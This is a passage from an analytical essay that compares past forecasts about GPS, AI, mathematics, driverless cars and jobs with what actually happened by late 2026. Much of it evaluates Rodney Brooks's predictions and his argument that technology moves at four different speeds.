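- **Phones.** Brooks's claim is most plausible here. A receiver that fits inside a phone was a long way from the sets that engineers were designing in the 1970s, and its value depends on mobile networks and digital maps that other industries had to build.

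Early planners foresaw more kinds of use than Brooks acknowledges, but they seem to have greatly underestimated how widely GPS would spread. Weeden writes that, in many respects, even its more ardent supporters did not expect today's reliance on it.

### Jamming and spoofing

Military planners recognised early that this reliance carries a risk. GPS signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a stronger transmitter on the same frequency can drown them out, which is called jamming. Spoofing means broadcasting false signals that make a receiver report the wrong position or time. At a military conference in 1994, an executive from the receiver manufacturer Magnavox displayed two homemade jammers not much bigger than a cigarette packet. According to McLaughlin, the executive said they could block every civilian receiver within ten miles.

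Iraq used GPS jammers against US bombs in 2003, with little success. Civilian aircraft have since proved more vulnerable to interference. Weeden cites a 2024 report by OpsGroup, an association of people who work in international flight operations, which found that interference was affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly in the Middle East, around the Black Sea and near Russia. Most of this interference was a side effect of armed conflict. Some truck drivers have also used jammers to stop their employers from tracking them.

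Weeden traces part of the problem to US policy. The military wanted to be able to deny GPS to an enemy, so it had less reason to protect the civil signal against deliberate attack. The government also switched off Loran, an older radio system that ships could have used as a backup. O'Connor and colleagues estimated that losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, and up to 50% more if a long failure fell during the spring planting season. In April 2025 the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into how to encourage alternatives to GPS.

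## Forecasts about AI compared with what happened

Dated forecasts support Brooks's claim that people overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s.

### The 1960s and 1980s

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They were far from that in 1985, and in 2026 robots still cannot do most household or care work. Ridley's rule of thumb is that people expect too little of a technology over twenty years, but Simon expected far too much. His forecast fits Amara's law only if the short run lasts several decades.

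In the 1980s, people were excited about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls the promise that these systems would capture everything experts knew and let companies lay off workers, but he doesn't say who made it or when. The goals of Japan's Fifth Generation project are easier to check. In 1981, its planners proposed to build, within about ten years, computers that could reason from stored expert knowledge, converse in ordinary language and translate. As the project ended in 1992, the New York Times reported that it had missed many of its goals. Officials may have aimed high to win funding, so these goals are not a pure forecast, but they fit the pattern Brooks describes of expecting too much in the short term. Machines that converse and translate well arrived about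 30 years after the deadline.

There is less evidence that people in those decades expected too little of AI in the long run. Brooks cites *Star Trek*, whose writers in 1966 imagined a spaceship computer three centuries in the future. It looked laughable within thirty years. But the writers needed a computer that suited the plot and were not trying to predict what real computers would be like.

### What AI could not do in 2017

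In his 2017 essay, Brooks made two claims about AI's limits that are specific enough to check. He wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He also wrote that a system able to label a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering simple questions about it, such as whether a person can eat a Frisbee or whether a three-month-old can play.

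Both claims were fair in 2017. Brooks didn't say how long they would remain true, so they weren't forecasts, but he used the first to argue that AI was a long way from writing better AI.

AI made the statement about programs out of date between about 2022 and 2023. *The Robots Are Coming* (Finnie-Ansley et al., 2022) reports that the score of OpenAI's Codex model on two tests in an introductory programming course would have ranked 17th among 71 students. Writing short programs, as the tests required, is not quite the same as understanding someone else's code, but by 2023 chatbots could also explain a page of code and find mistakes in it. The Frisbee statement remained true for about as long. In April 2022 DeepMind presented Flamingo, a model that answered open-ended questions about pictures, and in September 2023 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users ask about their own photos.

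So both gaps closed in five or six years. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) acknowledged "real progress" in coding assistants over the previous year or so but called coding a narrow field.

### Mathematics

A 2022 forecasting tournament provides a better test, because its 169 participants gave probabilities for events with clear outcomes. Some were experts on the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in earlier contests. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

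A single surprise is weak evidence of underestimation, because an event with a probability of 8.6% should still happen about one time in twelve. But the participants also gave low odds to the scores that language models achieved on three other tests, which covered competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and reading comprehension. On average, superforecasters gave the four results a probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The same advances in language models produced all four results, so it's safer to treat them as one large underestimate than as four separate ones.

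The forecasts looked about three years ahead, and under Amara's law we would expect overestimates over such a short period. The participants did overestimate progress in green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The low AI forecasts therefore don't seem to reflect general pessimism about technology.

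AI soon went far beyond school contests. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on hundreds of open research problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 results from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model. Of the results, 63% were full solutions and 27% solved special cases. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) wrote in December that leading AI systems had become superhuman at finding solutions to open problems.

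Many mathematicians were astonished. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the October results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Such reactions are weaker evidence than forecasts written down beforehand, but they support the same conclusion as the tournament.

In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell also predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A program settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra, in 1996, though people can disagree about how important that was. The results of 2026 meet the description on any reading. Experts were decades too early in 1958 and too cautious in 2022. This resembles Amara's law only if the short and long run are counted from the birth of the technology. Both forecasts looked ahead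 ten years or less, so counted from the dates they were made, both were short-run forecasts, and they erred in opposite directions.

The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results. One result is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which is used throughout signal processing, but the gain is so small that he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. He does expect some of the new ideas to prove useful once people understand them.

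### Driverless cars

Car industry executives, by contrast, expected progress too soon. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives made around 2017. Eighteen were for 2025 or earlier, and he reports that none of those has come true, even late.

Brooks's verdict depends partly on what counts as self-driving. In 2017 people took it to mean that no human would help the car. Waymo, the Google sister company that leads the US market, has remote staff who can look through a car's cameras and tell it what to do. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog formed and waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks says people believe that remote staff step in every few miles, though the companies do not publish how often this happens.

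By a looser standard, driverless taxis have arrived, although they are still few. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported in September that Waymo was operating in 14 cities. Waymo admitted riders gradually in some of them at first, but its *From the road* (2026) announced in October that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September and that nearly half of the miles its cars drove had no passenger. Bloomberg's estimates for each city, cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to about 3,600 cars nationwide.

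### Brooks's own predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published his own forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel in *My Dated Predictions*, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He gave most events a NET date ("no earlier than"), some a BY date, and some the label "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

A NET date is wrong only if the event comes earlier, which would mean Brooks was too pessimistic. The prediction still counts as correct if the event comes fifty years late or never. A sceptic who uses mostly NET dates will therefore score well whenever progress is slow. Brooks's overall verdict in January 2026 was stricter than his formal scoring. He wrote that his predictions had held up pretty well but that he had been "a little too optimistic". Robots were a large part of the reason. For example, he had predicted that a laboratory robot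 would be able to find its way around an ordinary cluttered home no earlier than 2026, and he had seen no such demonstration.

Brooks's predictions about taxis show how much the definitions matter. He said that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) counted services with remote human help, which made his prediction easier to disprove, and still declared it correct 18 months early. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and doubted that it could then expand fivefold in a year. Waymo passed ten by September, so it would need to expand three- to fourfold to reach 50, which still looks unlikely.

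Brooks did not apply the relaxed definition to another prediction, that no driverless taxi service in a major city would let people choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032. He conceded in January 2025 that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but discounted it because of the remote staff. He also made the stronger objection that the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. At the end of July 2026, a Waymo left him somewhere other than his house after he had spent over 20 minutes on the line with customer support. If remote help is acceptable for the 50-city prediction, it should be acceptable here too, in which case Brooks was probably several years too pessimistic.

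His best-known success also needs qualification. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody would already have published papers about it. He counts the prediction as met by large language models, which took off in 2023 and rest on a paper from June 2017. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date. New Savanna (2022) quotes him as saying that the next big thing would be something "to replace Deep Learning" as the hot topic. He was right that something big would come, but large language models are themselves a form of deep learning and did not replace it.

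### Jobs

In 2017, Brooks mocked a MarketWatch story forecasting that robots would take half of existing jobs in 10 to 20 years. The story appeared to say that the number of US grounds and maintenance workers would fall from 1 million to 50,000. Brooks replied that no robots were doing those jobs at the time and that there had been no realistic demonstrations of robots doing them.

The figures probably go back to *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. It put the probability that machines could do groundskeeping at 95%, and a fall from 1 million to 50,000 is a 95% cut. If this is the source, somebody treated that probability as the share of groundskeepers who would lose their jobs.

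The forecast's window runs from 2027 to 2037, so it is too early to judge it fully. But US unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or roughly 0.1% of US jobs. Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend. Layoff counts exclude people whom companies decide not to hire, and hiring has stalled, so the true effect could be larger. Even so, the early end of the window is almost certainly wrong.

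The forecast for 2037 is harder to judge. The story predicted some of the heaviest losses in jobs that require physical presence, where robots have made little progress, while Goldman sees AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. If AI does replace half of all jobs by 2037, it may well start with jobs other than those the story singled out.

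| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any human work by 1985 | Not achieved | Too high |
| Fifth Generation planners, 1981 | Computers that reason, converse and translate in about ten years | Many goals missed by 1992 | Too high |
| Executives, about 2017 | 18 predictions about self-driving cars for dates up to 2025 | None met, by Brooks's definition | Too high |
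| MarketWatch, 2017 | Robots take half of jobs in 10 to 20 years | Few losses so far | Too high for 2027; open for 2037 |
| Brooks, 2018 | No taxis with free choice of stops before 2032 | Close equivalent by 2025, with remote help | Too low if remote help counts |
| Tournament, 2022 | 2.3% to 8.6% chance of the Olympiad result | Achieved in July 2025 | Too low |

Since 2017, forecasters have most clearly overestimated the progress of self-driving vehicles and underestimated how well AI would perform on tests.

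### Four speeds

In August 2026, Brooks explained this kind of difference by arguing that research, hype, deployment and economic change move at four different speeds, and that people make bad predictions when they jump from one to another. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, after which major improvements may come every six months or so. Hype moves faster still. He saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco buses in mid-2025, but a year later almost every bus had them. Deployment at scale typically takes 20 years or more, even for software, and reshaping an economy takes more than 50.

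His figure for software is the easiest to test. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a total of 1.2 billion, which appears to cover all the company's users. Even counting from the 2017 research paper, reaching that total took nine years, compared with his figure of 20.

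The long delays Brooks describes fit driverless cars much better than chatbots. His main software example is Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991, which Microsoft did not adopt until 2012. Companies had to build their own systems around Linux, and the first users of GPS had to buy a receiver, whereas anyone with a phone or a web browser could try ChatGPT in a minute. Brooks drew a similar distinction in 2017, when he wrote that another copy of a program costs almost nothing to deploy but cars and factory equipment stay in use for decades.

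Brooks could fairly reply that weekly use is a low bar, since somebody who asks a chatbot for one recipe counts as a weekly user. He expects slow deployment because businesses wait to see how others get on or don't want to change how they work, and user numbers don't measure that. The jobs figures are consistent with his view, since more than a billion people use the software but companies have attributed few layoffs to it.

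A reader commenting on Brooks's post asked whether generative AI might be shortening the cycle to about ten years. Brooks answered that people always believe their own time is different. That is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't explain ChatGPT's growth, and a 20-year cycle is already wrong for software that people can use on devices they own. Firms that must reorganise around AI have had only four years to do so, so it is still unknown whether 20 years is also wrong for them.
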